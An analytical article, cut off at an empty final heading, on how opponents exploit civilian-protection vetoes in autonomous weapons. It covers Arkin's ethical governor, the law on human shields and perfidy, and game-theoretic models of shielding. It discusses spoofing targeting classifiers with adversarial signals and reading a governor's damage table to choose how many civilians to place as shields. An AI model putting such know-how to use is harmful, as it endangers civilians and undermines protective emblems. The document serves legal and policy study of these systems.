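# How opponents exploit civilian-protection vetoes in weapon systems: human shields, perfidy and spoofing

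## How a protective veto works and what the law of war protects

A protective veto is a rule in a weapon or targeting system that blocks an attack when the system detects signs of protected people, places or status, such as a crowd of civilians near the target, a hospital, a red cross painted on a roof, or a soldier with raised hands. Engineers have proposed such rules mainly for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each shot, but a weapon fired by a person could also have one.

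An opponent who knows the rule can try to trigger the veto with real civilians or by faking signs of protection. Human shields are protected people whose presence serves to deter an attack on a military target, whether someone forced them there or they came by choice. Fake signs of protection include civilian clothes on a fighter or a red crescent on an ammunition truck. Spoofing, which means feeding a sensor or classifier false signals so that it reports something that is not there, can trigger the veto without any disguise that a person would notice. People who study these systems disagree about whether the veto should therefore be looser, stay as it is or take another form. Much of the disagreement depends on what the software checks and what the law protects.

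### The ethical governor

In the late 2000s, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and several colleagues designed one such veto in detail, including pseudocode, with funding from the US Army Research Office. They called it an ethical governor, after the device James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep them within safe limits. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe it as a "bolt-on component" between the software that proposes the robot's actions and the actuators that carry them out. Every lethal action has to pass through it. Designers can make the upstream software as aggressive as they like. In the simulations below, that software proposed attacking every enemy it identified.

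The robot's controller proposes a response, ρ, in a given situation. The governor must ensure that ρ is not in U, the set of all unethical lethal responses. If it is, the governor replaces it with the null response ø, which means doing nothing, or with a permissible alternative.

The governor relies on perception software for all its sensing. For each candidate target, the software supplies a pair (p, λ), where p is a class such as "combatant" or "noncombatant" and λ measures how certain the classification is. Mission planners set a threshold τ for each class before the operation. If τ for combatants were 0.9 and the software classified a target as a combatant with certainty 0.8, the target would be ineligible, and the robot could manoeuvre for a better view instead of firing.

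Every later step depends on λ being correct. Arkin and colleagues assume accurate identification in their research, but they concede that it was beyond the state of the art in most situations when they wrote. They expected machines to outperform humans at it eventually, because machines process information faster and can draw on more sensors from more vantage points.

The designers call the rules constraints. Each constraint is a record of whether the rule is a prohibition or an obligation, its source, whether it is active on this mission, its meaning in plain language, and its logical form. Prohibitions come from the law of war and from the rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders about when its members may or must fire. Obligations come only from the rules of engagement. The law-of-war prohibitions stay in long-term memory across missions, and changing one requires special two-key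 permission. For example, the prohibition on attacking cultural property applies when the system has identified the target and the target is close to a cultural landmark.

The checks run in a fixed order, and only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists and a human has accepted responsibility.

1. The certainty measure must reach the threshold for that class of target. Otherwise the robot does not attack.
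2. Every active prohibition must come out false. A single true one suppresses the attack.
3. At least one active obligation must come out true. If the orders do not require an attack, the robot holds fire even though nothing forbids it.
4. The software must find a weapon and a release point that keep civilian harm acceptable for this target. If it finds none, the robot does not attack.

The third check is stricter than the rules soldiers usually work under, which often permit them to fire without requiring it. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) argue in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that a machine should kill only when its orders require it, partly because this makes it easier to trace who is responsible.

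The governor suppresses lethal action through a gate in front of the actuators, called the "lethality permitter". When a constraint fails, the governor sends the gate a message, the gate replaces the lethal action with a harmless one, and the robot resumes its mission. The governor also reports which constraint failed, so that the planning software or a human commander can look for an alternative. If a target has surrendered or is wounded, the system reclassifies the person as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner. The software rebuilds its evidence on every cycle, so a veto lasts only as long as the facts behind it. For example, a convoy can be attacked again once it drives away from a landmark.

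The search in the fourth check starts with the most effective weapon and tries every release point from which that weapon would neutralise the target. It throws out release points that would break a prohibition, estimates the casualties and structural damage for the rest, and keeps the least harmful one. If even that one is too harmful given the target's importance, the software moves to a less effective weapon and searches again. A table in the prototype fixes what counts as too harmful. It sets the expected collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property, against the military necessity of the target:

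| Necessity level | No damage | Low damage | Medium damage | High damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | allowed | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| 2 | allowed | allowed | blocked | blocked |
| 3 | allowed | allowed | allowed | blocked |
| 4 | allowed | allowed | allowed | blocked |
| 5 (highest) | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |

The designers described these values as purely hypothetical, and they made up the weapons data too: a 90% effectiveness for a 500-pound bomb against a small convoy, for example, and 2% for a chain gun. The shape of the table matters more than its entries. Civilians in general get graded protection that shrinks as the target grows in importance, and at level 5 the table no longer blocks anything. A hospital gets a prohibition, which no level of military necessity outweighs. So the same machine contains a flat bar for some things and a sliding scale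 for others. (MinAI, a later proposal by Galliott and Scholz, would veto only attacks on protected symbols, sites and people who surrender.)

### Two simulated attacks

Arkin's group tested the governor in MissionLab, a robot simulator. A simulated unmanned aircraft carrying four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 guided bombs flew a hunter-killer mission over an area with two designated kill zones. The first zone contained a cemetery, and the second contained a hospital and an apartment building. The group assumed there were no high-priority targets in the area and set military necessity at 2.

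In the first scenario, the aircraft finds a group of enemy fighters attending a funeral in the cemetery, and the controller proposes an attack. The governor's evidence includes that the target is in a kill zone, that the system has identified it, that it is a muster of troops, and that it is close to a cultural landmark. The identification and the landmark together trigger the cultural-property prohibition, so the governor suppresses the attack at the second check and reports the reason to the commander. Arkin and colleagues took the case from a September 2006 Associated Press report that the US military had also declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral.

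In the second scenario, an enemy convoy stands in the second kill zone, with the hospital a short distance to the west, the crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition applies to the convoy itself, and the orders require engaging enemy convoys. The attack therefore reaches the fourth check, where the software tries different release points. It rejects those that would damage the hospital, because that is prohibited, and those that would damage the apartment building, because the mission tolerates only limited collateral damage. It then finds a release point for a GBU-12 that spares both buildings. The governor permits the attack, although the blast may still kill the people in the taxi.

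Both runs show that the logic works as its designers intended. They did not test how the governor would perform against an opponent trying to exploit it, because the simulator supplied the facts and nobody in either scenario tried to deceive the aircraft.

### The operator's override

A human operator can override the governor's decision in either direction, releasing a weapon it has blocked or blocking one it has released. The design expresses this as an exclusive OR, so the weapon can fire only if the governor permits it or the operator overrides, but not both.

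The procedure is designed to make stopping an attack easier than overriding a veto. One operator can stop an attack immediately from the console without first explaining why. Firing against a veto requires coded authorisations from two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. Before they give them, the screen lists every prohibition the shot would violate, with the reasoning behind it, and the operator has to check off each one. The system logs the override and notifies US military legal counsel and international authorities.

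Even with these safeguards, Arkin and colleagues write of the operator's power to override a veto that "it may be wise to omit it entirely". Operators could then not use the machine to break the law, and the system could err only by holding fire. Omitting the override is attractive if the main worry is an unlawful attack, but less so if it is deception, because a commander who could see that a red cross was fake could not release the weapon.

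### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Arkin's group meant the prohibitions to encode the law of war, also known as international humanitarian law. Most of the relevant rules are in a 1977 treaty published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, which lawyers usually call Additional Protocol I. It governs international armed conflicts, broadly wars between states. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, but several major military powers had not. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed it. Customary law, the unwritten law that develops from what states do because they believe they are legally obliged to, also binds these countries and contains many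 of the same rules.

Distinction is the most basic of them. Article 48 of the Protocol requires the parties to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct attacks only at military objectives. Under Article 51(3), civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Article 41 protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender or is helpless from wounds, provided they attempt no hostile act or escape. Article 50(1) presumes that a person of uncertain status is a civilian, and Article 52(3) makes a similar presumption for houses, schools and places of worship. The threshold τ is an engineer's version of these presumptions, but the treaty gives no number, so the mission's planners have to choose one.

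An attack on a lawful target must still be proportionate. Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) prohibit it if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". A lawful attack may therefore kill civilians. The law has no equivalent of the governor's table, so a commander has to judge what is excessive before the attack, and reasonable commanders may differ.

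Article 57 also requires those who plan an attack to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and warn civilians in advance unless circumstances do not permit it. The legal rule closest to a protective veto is Article 57(2)(b), which obliges an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military, is specially protected, or that the attack would cause excessive civilian harm. Article 58 requires defenders, to the maximum extent feasible, to try to move civilians away from military objectives and to avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas.

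### Human shields

Article 51(7) of the Protocol forbids a party to use the presence or movements of civilians to make a place immune from military operations. Article 12(4) forbids using medical units in the same way. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 had already banned the practice for prisoners of war (Third Convention, Article 23) and for civilians in the hands of a foreign power (Fourth Convention, Article 28). The Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, makes using human shields in an international armed conflict a war crime.

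According to the legal scholar Michael Schmitt in *Human Shields in International Humanitarian Law*, the offence depends on the commander's intent. Troops who retreat down a road full of fleeing civilians break the rule only if they mingle with the civilians on purpose to prevent an attack. Intent is hard to prove, but conduct sometimes reveals it, as in 2003, when Iraqi fighters regularly veered towards civilian vehicles when American attack helicopters appeared. Intent also distinguishes a breach of Article 51(7) from a breach of Article 58. A force that needlessly sets up next to a village may breach Article 58 without having used anyone as a shield, and that breach is not a war crime.

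Schmitt considers the ban irrefutably part of customary law, which would mean it also binds the United States and Israel. The evidence is strong but not uniform. The US Navy's 2007 handbook on the law of naval operations forbids deliberate shielding, but when US military lawyers identified the parts of the Protocol they accepted as custom in a 1986 memorandum, they cited neither Article 51(7) nor Article 12(4). Custom matters even more in civil wars. Bouchié de Belle (2008) points out in *Chained to cannons or wearing targets on their T-shirts* that no treaty rule expressly bans human shields in such wars, and the Rome Statute's war crime of using human shields does not extend to them.

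Under Article 51(8), an attacker's obligations towards civilians remain in force even if the defender violates its own, so people forced to act as shields still count in the proportionality judgement. The status of voluntary shields is more contested. Bouchié de Belle argues that they take no direct part in the fighting and therefore keep full protection. Schmitt thinks the difference between compelled and voluntary shields affects both proportionality and precautions. Whichever scholar is right, a machine would probably have to treat both groups alike, because a camera cannot easily tell a volunteer from a hostage.

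### Perfidy, ruses and protective emblems

The treaty text supports the view that human shielding is not perfidy, because perfidy requires deception about protected status and the shields really are civilians. Bouchié de Belle holds this view, while the jurist Frédéric de Mulinen has called the intentional use of a population as a shield perfidy.

Article 37(1) of the Protocol prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy, which it defines as inviting the adversary's confidence in a legal protection with intent to betray that confidence. Its examples include feigning surrender, wounds or civilian status. A fighter who approaches a checkpoint in civilian clothes and opens fire on the guards commits perfidy. Article 37(2) permits ruses because they mislead the enemy without invoking legal protection. Examples include camouflage, mock operations, misinformation and decoys,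 such as inflatable tanks that draw enemy missiles.

If a fighter puts on civilian clothes only to keep a drone from firing, and the trick does not kill, injure or capture anyone, it appears to fall outside Article 37, regardless of the dispute over whether a machine can be the victim of perfidy. The fighter may still breach Article 44(3), which requires combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians while they attack or prepare to attack. When the nature of the fighting makes this impossible, they must at least carry their arms openly during each engagement and while the enemy can see them deploying for an attack.

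The law is stricter about emblems. Article 38 prohibits improper use of the red cross and red crescent, even if no one is harmed and the user doesn't intend to betray anyone's trust. An army that paints a red cross on an ammunition truck breaks the rule even if the truck never comes near an enemy. A 2005 protocol added a third protective emblem, the red crystal. Article 38 also prohibits deliberate misuse of the flag of truce and the emblem for cultural property.

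### When a protected site loses its protection

Ordinary civilian buildings lose protection fairly easily. Under Article 52(2), an object becomes a military objective if its use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances. Schmitt gives the example of an apartment building that soldiers use as an observation post. Damage to the building then no longer counts in the proportionality judgement, but harm to any residents still inside does.

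Hospitals lose their protection less easily. Under Article 13 of the Protocol, a civilian medical unit stays protected unless someone uses it, outside its humanitarian function, to commit acts harmful to the enemy. Even then, protection ends only after a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, has gone unheeded. Harmful acts do not include staff carrying light weapons to defend themselves or their patients, the use of armed guards, the presence of weapons taken from the wounded, or the presence of fighters for medical reasons.

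Article 53 prohibits hostile acts against monuments, works of art and places of worship that form part of the heritage of peoples, and it prohibits using them to support the military effort. It has no exception for sites that the enemy misuses, but it leaves in place the 1954 Hague Convention on cultural property, which allows a waiver where military necessity imperatively requires one. For states that have joined it, a 1999 protocol to the convention limits the waiver to cases where the site has become a military objective through its function and the attacker has no feasible alternative that would bring a similar advantage.

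The governor's prohibitions are broader than the law they encode. Article 53 protects certain sites from hostile acts, whereas the coded rule blocks any attack on a target near a landmark. Arkin and colleagues state that the law of war put the fighters at the funeral off limits because of where they stood. That is doubtful for an ordinary cemetery, where the legality of a strike would more likely have depended on the expected harm to the mourners. The hospital rule has a similar gap. It follows Article 18 of the Fourth Geneva Convention in saying that hospitals may "in no circumstances" be attacked, but it has no counterpart to Article 19, under which protection can end after an unheeded warning. To apply the full law, the software would have to recognise an act harmful to the enemy, without counting the presence of guards or wounded fighters as one, and track whether anyone had issued a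 warning and how long ago. The constraints in the demonstration have no terms for any of this. If an opponent fired mortars from a hospital courtyard, the governor would block an attack even after the hospital had lost its legal protection, unless two people overrode the veto.

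## Why a predictable veto invites opponents to trigger it

An opponent who knows the rule could get the ethical governor to block an attack by placing mortars in a hospital courtyard or by putting a red crescent on the roof of an ammunition truck. The software would have classified the hospital correctly, and firing anyway would endanger patients. It would have misclassified the truck, which carries no patients.

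### Real and false triggers

A real trigger is a protected person or object that is actually present. Suppose a commander puts twenty villagers on the roof of an arms depot, and a drone holds its fire because of them. The veto has worked as its designers intended, and the wrongful act is the commander's use of human shields. A better camera would not help the attacker, because it would only confirm that the villagers are there.

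A false trigger is a sign of protection that is untrue. Here the veto errs: it spares a lawful target and saves no civilian by doing so. Better sensors or intelligence could correct this kind of error, at least in principle. The main tactics divide as follows:

| Tactic | Trigger | What the system detects | What a strike would hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human shields | Real | Civilians at or near the target | The target and the civilians |
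| Civilian dress on a fighter | False | A person who looks like a civilian | A fighter |
| Protective emblem on a military vehicle | False | A red cross, red crescent or red crystal | A military vehicle and its crew |
| Feigned surrender | False | Raised hands or a white flag | A fighter who has not surrendered |
| Sensor spoofing | False | A signal or pattern linked to protected status | A military target, or nothing at all |

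With spoofing, unlike the other false triggers, a person on the scene may see nothing odd. Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei describe a scenario in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026). A surveillance system sees a convoy that emits humanitarian transponder codes, moves like a medical evacuation and matches entries in a registry of protected vehicles. It recommends holding fire, and a second system, which controls the weapons, accepts the recommendation. Minutes later the unmanned convoy releases armed drones that kill the defenders. The convoy's signals have an agreed meaning, but the three lawyers also consider an adversarial input, a broadcast that sounds like random noise to a human and leads the enemy's classifier to report a medical convoy.

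Tactics that the software cannot distinguish can differ in law. Price (2020), in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, gives the example of a force that sends a small party forward under a flag of truce solely to delay the enemy. This breaks the ban on misusing the flag but not the ban on perfidy, because the trick kills, injures or captures nobody. A veto triggered by white flags would respond in the same way whether the party meant to delay the enemy, open fire or surrender.

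Some cases combine the two kinds of trigger. If fighters in civilian clothes stand in a crowd, software that identifies the fighters still has to account for the civilians around them. Ordinary camouflage is neither kind. Netting over a tank might lower the governor's certainty below its threshold and make it hold fire, but the tank's crew would not have claimed any protection.

### What the governor's table offers an opponent

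The governor's table of acceptable collateral damage shows how much shielding an opponent needs. At necessity level 2, which applied in both simulated attacks, an enemy can stop an attack on a convoy by raising the estimated collateral damage from low to medium. At levels 3 and 4 the estimate has to reach high, and at level 5 no number of civilians will stop the attack.

Shields have to rule out even the least harmful shot the software can find. A crowd just large enough to move that shot's estimated harm into the medium column protects a level-2 convoy as well as a much larger crowd would. An opponent who only wants to save the convoy therefore has no reason to endanger more people than the threshold requires, although one who has to guess where the threshold lies may bring extra people to be safe. Because the table uses estimated harm, dummies would raise the estimate as much as real people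 if the system mistook them for people.

*The Paradox of Using Human Shields in War* (2014), a blog post from the journal *Ethics & International Affairs*, describes much the same pattern in wars between armies and guerrillas. Shielding works for an arms depot or a single militant because there are many similar targets, and the attacker does better to look for another one than to kill a crowd. It does not work for a missile launcher that is primed to fire. It also depends on the attacker respecting civilian immunity. Officers decide case by case whether to attack a shielded target, and their decisions vary. The governor would decide from the same table every time, so an opponent who had worked out the table could rely on its decisions.

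The prohibition on attacks near cultural landmarks gives an opponent more protection than the table does, because it stops an attack at every level of necessity, even if no civilians are nearby. An army that parked a missile launcher beside an empty monument would be safer from the governor than one that surrounded the launcher with people. Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, mentions that Iraq parked jets next to its archaeological sites during the 1991 Gulf War. The law protects the sites but gives the jets no immunity of their own, though an attacker might have to call off the strike if the expected damage to the site were excessive.

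The landmark is real, and the sensor reports it correctly. The extra protection arises because the coded rule is stricter than the law, a gap engineers could narrow without better perception. The governor's hospital rule already comes closer to what is needed, since it did not block the simulated strike on a nearby convoy. A landmark rule that tested for damage to the site instead of the target's distance from it would protect a parked jet much less. Designers who add a safety margin around a protected category should expect opponents to place military targets inside it.

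### When shielding pays

A simple model makes the opponent's choice explicit. Suppose that an unshielded target is certain to be destroyed. The opponent can surround it with civilians, and will do so when

(1 − q)v + qnb > c

Here v is the value to the opponent of saving the target, q is the chance that the attacker strikes anyway, n is the number of civilians present, and b is what the opponent gains from each civilian killed. The last variable, c, is what the opponent loses by shielding, including the effort of gathering people, the anger of those people, and any punishment the opponent expects. The first term is the benefit if the shield works, and the second is the benefit if it fails and the attacker kills the civilians, whose deaths the opponent can use as propaganda.

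If a veto never fails and nobody can override it, q is 0. An override, a looser threshold or an unreliable sensor raises q. The table below uses the illustrative values v = 10, c = 2 and n = 20, and assumes that a strike kills all 20 civilians. The net gain is the left side of the inequality minus c.

| Chance of a strike anyway (q) | Net gain, b = 0 | Expected deaths, b = 0 | Net gain, b = 0.2 | Expected deaths, b = 0.2 |
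|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 14 | 3.8 | 14 |
| 0.9 | −1 | 0 (no shielding) | 2.6 | 18 |
| 1 | −2 | 0 (no shielding) | 2 | 20 |

If the opponent gains nothing from civilian deaths, it benefits from shielding until q reaches 0.8, which is 1 − c/v. Below that point, every increase in q leads to more deaths, because the opponent keeps shielding and the attacker fires more often. Expected deaths per incident rise from 10 at q = 0.5 to almost 16 just below 0.8. Above 0.8 the opponent stops shielding and the toll falls to zero. On these assumptions, a partly loosened veto does the most harm. An attacker who wants to deter shielding by firing through it has to be nearly certain to fire, and the opponent has to believe this.

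But if the opponent gains something from each civilian death, say b = 0.2, it benefits from shielding at every value of q, and loosening the veto only increases the deaths, up to 20 when the attacker always fires. This holds whenever nb is greater than c, which with these numbers means b above 0.1. If b rose above 0.5, the opponent would value the deaths more than the target and would want the attacker to strike. Much of the dispute over loosening the veto therefore depends on the size of b, which probably varies between opponents and between wars.

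There are reasons to think b is often above zero. Vestner observes in *Addressing the Use of Human Shields* that civilian casualties may undermine the legitimacy of an attacker who strikes a shielded target. According to an opinion piece in Compact, the political scientist Alan Kuperman has argued that the prospect of international protection can lead insurgents to provoke retaliation in the hope that outrage will bring foreign intervention. Neither argument includes an estimate of b. But an opponent whose own supporters are the shields may be worse off if they die, which would make b negative and bring the break-even point below 0.8.

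The result also depends on the assumption that an unshielded target is certain to be destroyed. Civilian shields are less useful to an opponent who has another way to survive. If the target had a 40% chance of surviving without shields, because it could hide or move, then with b = 0 shielding would stop benefiting the opponent at q = 0.4 instead of 0.8.

The same inequality covers false triggers if n is 0 and q is the chance that the attacker sees through the deception. The opponent gains nothing from anyone's death, so faking is worthwhile when (1 − q)v exceeds c. Faking may be hard to deter because c can be tiny. If a coat of paint has a c of 0.1 and protects a target with a v of 10, faking is worthwhile until the attacker detects 99% of fakes. The Lieber Institute article adds that an army could copy a successful spoofing technique across a fleet of machines, whereas old-fashioned perfidy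 needed people willing to carry it out each time. Copying would lower c further by spreading the cost of development over many uses.

### What a published model of shielding adds

In the simple model, the attacker's q is a fixed number. Humphreys (2026), in *Human shields*, a set of slides on work in progress, instead derives the attacker's response from the attacker's own interests. In the slides' model, rebels choose what share of their fighters, r, to place among civilians, and a state then chooses how much force, s, to use in populated areas. Both r and s range from 0 to 1. The state wants to kill fighters, but each unit of force lowers its payoff by θ, which measures how much it minds harming civilians. The parameter k measures how effective force is against the hidden fighters.

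One more unit of force kills rk fighters and reduces the state's payoff by θ. The state therefore attacks only if r, the share of fighters among civilians, exceeds θ/k. If everyone knows θ, the rebels place exactly θ/k of their fighters among civilians, provided that an attack would harm them more than the extra cover would help. With θ = 0.3 and k = 0.6, for instance, they would place half of their fighters there. The state would hold its fire and no civilian would die, but the threat of an attack would keep the rebels from mingling more.

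A coded veto with a known threshold comes close to this case. The opponent uses human shields up to that threshold, the system holds fire, and the fighters survive, to the attacker's disadvantage. The simple model gives the same result at q = 0. In both models, predictability invites shielding but also keeps the shields alive, though neither model counts the people the surviving fighters later kill. The result depends on Humphreys's assumption that costs rise in proportion to the force used. If each additional unit of force costs the state more than the last, some violence occurs even when everyone knows θ.

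In the basic version of the model, deaths become possible once the rebels and the watching public are unsure how much the state cares about civilians. The more abusive states then attack and reveal that they are abusive, while the moderate ones hold back and remain hard to tell apart. The rebels weigh the safety of mingling with civilians against the risk that the state is abusive. Both sides also care about the public's opinion of the state, which gives the rebels more reason to mingle and the state more reason to hold back. This suggests that a veto with an unpredictable override could be more dangerous for civilians than either a firm veto or a firm, well-known policy of firing.

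Humphreys also asks when rebels would mingle with civilians because they expect to be attacked, the case that b represents in the simple model. The conditions are fairly demanding. The rebels must care more about their reputation than the state does about its own, they must already be relatively popular, and the public must not assume that if one side is humane the other is not. A fixed gain per death leaves out these conditions, and civilians who see the rebels draw fire onto a village may blame the rebels.

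The slides end with a conjecture about reducing outside penalties for civilian deaths. With full information, the rebels would mingle less with civilians and the state would still not attack. With uncertainty, each kind of state that attacks would use more force. Humphreys calls this "likely bad news" but leaves the question open, and the slides contain no data. If the conjecture is right, loosening a veto could reduce shielding but increase the deaths when shielding occurs, and the total number of deaths would depend on how well the opponent understands the new rule.

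### When one side's violations change the other's restraint

The state Humphreys describes has a settled attitude to civilians, whereas in Morrow's account of the laws of war, restraint depends on what each side expects the other to do. Morrow, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, treats these laws as an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour that no party wants to abandon as long as the others keep to it. Treaties help each side know what to expect, but they cannot enforce themselves, so they hold only where the parties gain from following them or fear retaliation if they do not.

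In *Modeling Minutia*, Morrow (2009) describes a mathematical model in which soldiers from two armies meet in random pairs and each either honours or violates a rule. Each gets 0 if both honour it and −1 if both violate it. If only one violates it, the violator gets T, the temptation, minus t, a personal reluctance that varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the army. The victim gets V, the vulnerability, which is negative.

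The same payoffs can lead to very different rates of violation. With T = 0.2 and V = −1.1, again chosen for illustration, Morrow's equations have three equilibria, in which about 23%, about 87% and all of the soldiers violate the rule. The soldiers have the same characters in each but different expectations. Those who would rather comply start to break the rule when they think complying will get them killed. If being a victim is worse still, at V = −1.5, the only equilibrium is the one in which everyone violates the rule.

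False surrender is an obvious case of high vulnerability. Morrow describes how American troops in the Pacific war ignored white flags and stopped taking prisoners after Japanese soldiers had used such flags to lure them into the open. In his account, perfidy makes soldiers less willing to distinguish between military targets and protected people. Those harmed include soldiers on the perfidious side who sincerely want to surrender.

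A weapon without a crew may change this calculation, because a drone that waits too long is only a lost machine, while a soldier can lose his life. When V is closer to zero, Morrow's model allows an outcome in which one army always complies and the other violates the rule at a low, steady rate. With T = 0.2 and V = −0.1, a fifth of the soldiers on one side would cheat, and the other side would still prefer to tolerate it. The owner of a firm veto would have to accept roughly the same situation. This supports keeping vetoes on machines that put nobody at risk by holding fire, but is less helpful in the medical convoy scenario, where the deceived system was protecting people.

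Morrow built this model for soldiers and for rules such as those on prisoners, so applying it to uncrewed weapons extends it. A companion model of war between states gives less reason to hope that opponents will stop exploiting a veto on their own. In that model, violations raise a side's chance of winning the next battle and raise both sides' costs. If both sides would gain from violating but would lose more from the other's violations, the threat of retaliation can deter both, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If only one side would gain, the threat fails because the other side has no wish to retaliate in kind, and the side that gains is unlikely to keep any agreement.

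Human shielding often looks like this last case. An army that shields its depots with civilians gains only if its enemy is reluctant to kill them, so the side with the protective veto may gain nothing by shielding in return. In *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, the legal scholar Eric Posner draws the general lesson from the published version of this work that a state may break a law that puts it at a disadvantage, and that nobody can expect its enemy to comply with a law that disadvantages the enemy. Morrow's data on twentieth-century wars show that, of nine areas of the law, compliance was lowest on the treatment of civilians. That is consistent with the argument but does not establish it. In explaining such differences, Morrow gives more weight to how often individual soldiers have the chance to commit violations on their own initiative.

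The state model also implies that a side that stands to gain from breaking the rules at the outset will do so from the first day, because it has no reason to wait. An enemy might need a short time to learn how a new veto behaves before exploiting it, so an initial lull is not evidence that the enemy won't exploit it later.

### The compliance paradox

White, Kwik and Velenczei call the resulting problem for designers the "compliance paradox". The more faithfully a military builds its systems to recognise and respect protected status, the more an opponent gains by faking that status. Some lawyers expect machines to be harder to deceive than soldiers, since a machine feels no pity for a wounded man. The Lieber Institute article accepts that this view has some merit, but argues that the weakness lies in consistent rule-following, because an opponent can learn how a system will respond if it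 applies its rule reliably.

The paradox concerns false signs, but real shields create a similar problem. Devine observes in an essay on counterinsurgency that a policy of putting civilians' safety first makes them valuable to hide behind. Ignoring their safety would remove that value, but the moral objection is obvious. If the designer responds to real shields by weakening the veto, the weapon kills the people the veto exists to protect, whereas false signs do harm less directly, by endangering anyone who uses the same sign honestly.

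If five of a hundred vehicles displaying a red cross were fakes, a system that ignored the emblem would destroy 95 ambulances to reach five military vehicles, and few officers would want it. If sixty were fakes, the same system would still destroy forty ambulances, but a commander who was losing soldiers to the other sixty vehicles would be much more tempted to use it. Each fake makes the emblem a little less informative and the case for discounting it a little stronger. *Cyber Perfidy, Ruse, and Deception* (Roff 2016), a chapter in a book on the ethics of cyberwarfare, argues that this incentive would give states reason to degrade or disregard protective signals in automated systems.

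White and colleagues argue that the incentive becomes powerful if the law does not forbid the exploitation as perfidy, so they want lawyers to read the existing ban as covering the deception of machines. *Law-of-War Perfidy* (2014) describes the old idea behind the ban as "a pledge of minimum respect and trust between belligerents". In the simple model, a ban adds expected punishment to c. If c is 0.1 without the ban, and a fake protects a target worth 10 and works half the time, the opponent gains 4.9. With a 5% chance of being caught and convicted, the penalty would have to be worth 98, almost ten times the value of the target, to deter an opponent who cared only about the payoff. The ban on perfidy also does not cover a fake that merely averts a strike.

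If the law does not deter enough, designers will feel pressure to demand better proof of protected status. Computer scientists have studied this problem outside war, in settings such as college admissions, where people adjust their behaviour to a decision rule. They usually model it as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the others respond. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018), the decision-maker publishes a classifier and the candidates then change whatever features it examines. The designer of a veto is likewise the player who moves first.

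In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Dragan and colleagues (2018) prove that whenever a more conservative rule benefits the decision-maker in these models, it also increases the "social burden", roughly the effort that people who deserve a favourable decision must make to receive one. They also show that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* points to a reason for such differences, which is that some people find it harder than others to change their features.

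These proofs concern admissions and similar decisions, and they do not automatically apply to war. The concern about unequal burdens seems, if anything, more serious there. An armed group can study a weapon and prepare the signals it detects, while a family on a road at night does not know what those signals are. If designers required an encrypted transponder as well as a red cross, a well-funded medical service could comply, but a village ambulance might not. Secrecy would not solve the problem. Designers can hide a numerical threshold, but not the fact that a white flag or a red cross stops an attack, because people who need protection have to know which signs to show.

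## The case for loosening the veto

An attacker could give less weight to the presence of protected people instead of demanding better proof that they are protected. Several lawyers have argued for this, nearly always about human shields and rarely about false signs of protection. They write about what commanders may lawfully do, and none proposes a rule for software, so applying their arguments to a coded veto is always an inference.

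Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force major general at Duke Law School, complains in *No Good Options Against ISIS Barbarism* that stricter readings of the law let an enemy with enough civilians build legal "fortresses" around its fighters and equipment. He cites the summer of 2016, when Islamic State fighters left the Syrian town of Manbij in a convoy of 500 vehicles in which they had placed civilians. US forces held their fire for fear of hitting the civilians, and several hundred fighters escaped with their weapons. Dunlap argues that such fighters may later do more harm to civilians than a lawful strike would have done.

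### Who is responsible for the deaths

The mildest argument is that those who use human shields are legally responsible for the shields' deaths, provided the attacker took feasible precautions. Dunlap makes this argument and cites Hays Parks, a law-of-war scholar who worked for the US government until 2010, for the same view. JCFA's *Proportionality in Modern Asymmetrical Wars*, a study from a research centre in Jerusalem, likewise places responsibility on the side that chooses to fight from among civilians.

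In *A Chink in the Armor* (2012), Margaret Artz, then a law student at Vanderbilt University, compares the use of human shields to a bank robbery, in which criminal law normally holds the robber liable if a police officer shoots a hostage. The law professor Michael Dorf examines a similar case in *Human Shields in International Humanitarian Law and in Domestic Criminal Law* (2014), but his conclusion gives less support for loosening the veto. A gunman holds an innocent person in front of him and aims at a man who cannot safely retreat. If the man saves himself by shooting through the innocent person, Dorf concludes, New York law gives him no valid defence for the killing, because self-defence justifies force only against the attacker. The same would be true if the shot saved a hundred people. The law of war is already more permissive because it accepts proportionate civilian deaths, and Dorf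 thinks that anyone who wants to loosen it further must explain why nations deserve so much more leeway than individuals.

The two comparisons are compatible, because the robber and the person who fired can both be liable. The legal scholar Adil Haque makes this point about war in *Human Shields in the (Updated) Dept of Defense's Law of War Manual* (2016), writing that "attributing responsibility is not a zero-sum game". The enemy's blame is a good reason to prosecute its commanders, which Haque also wants, but it does not determine how many deaths are acceptable in an attack. The argument needs the further premise that deaths count for less when the enemy is to blame for them.

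### Discounting voluntary shields

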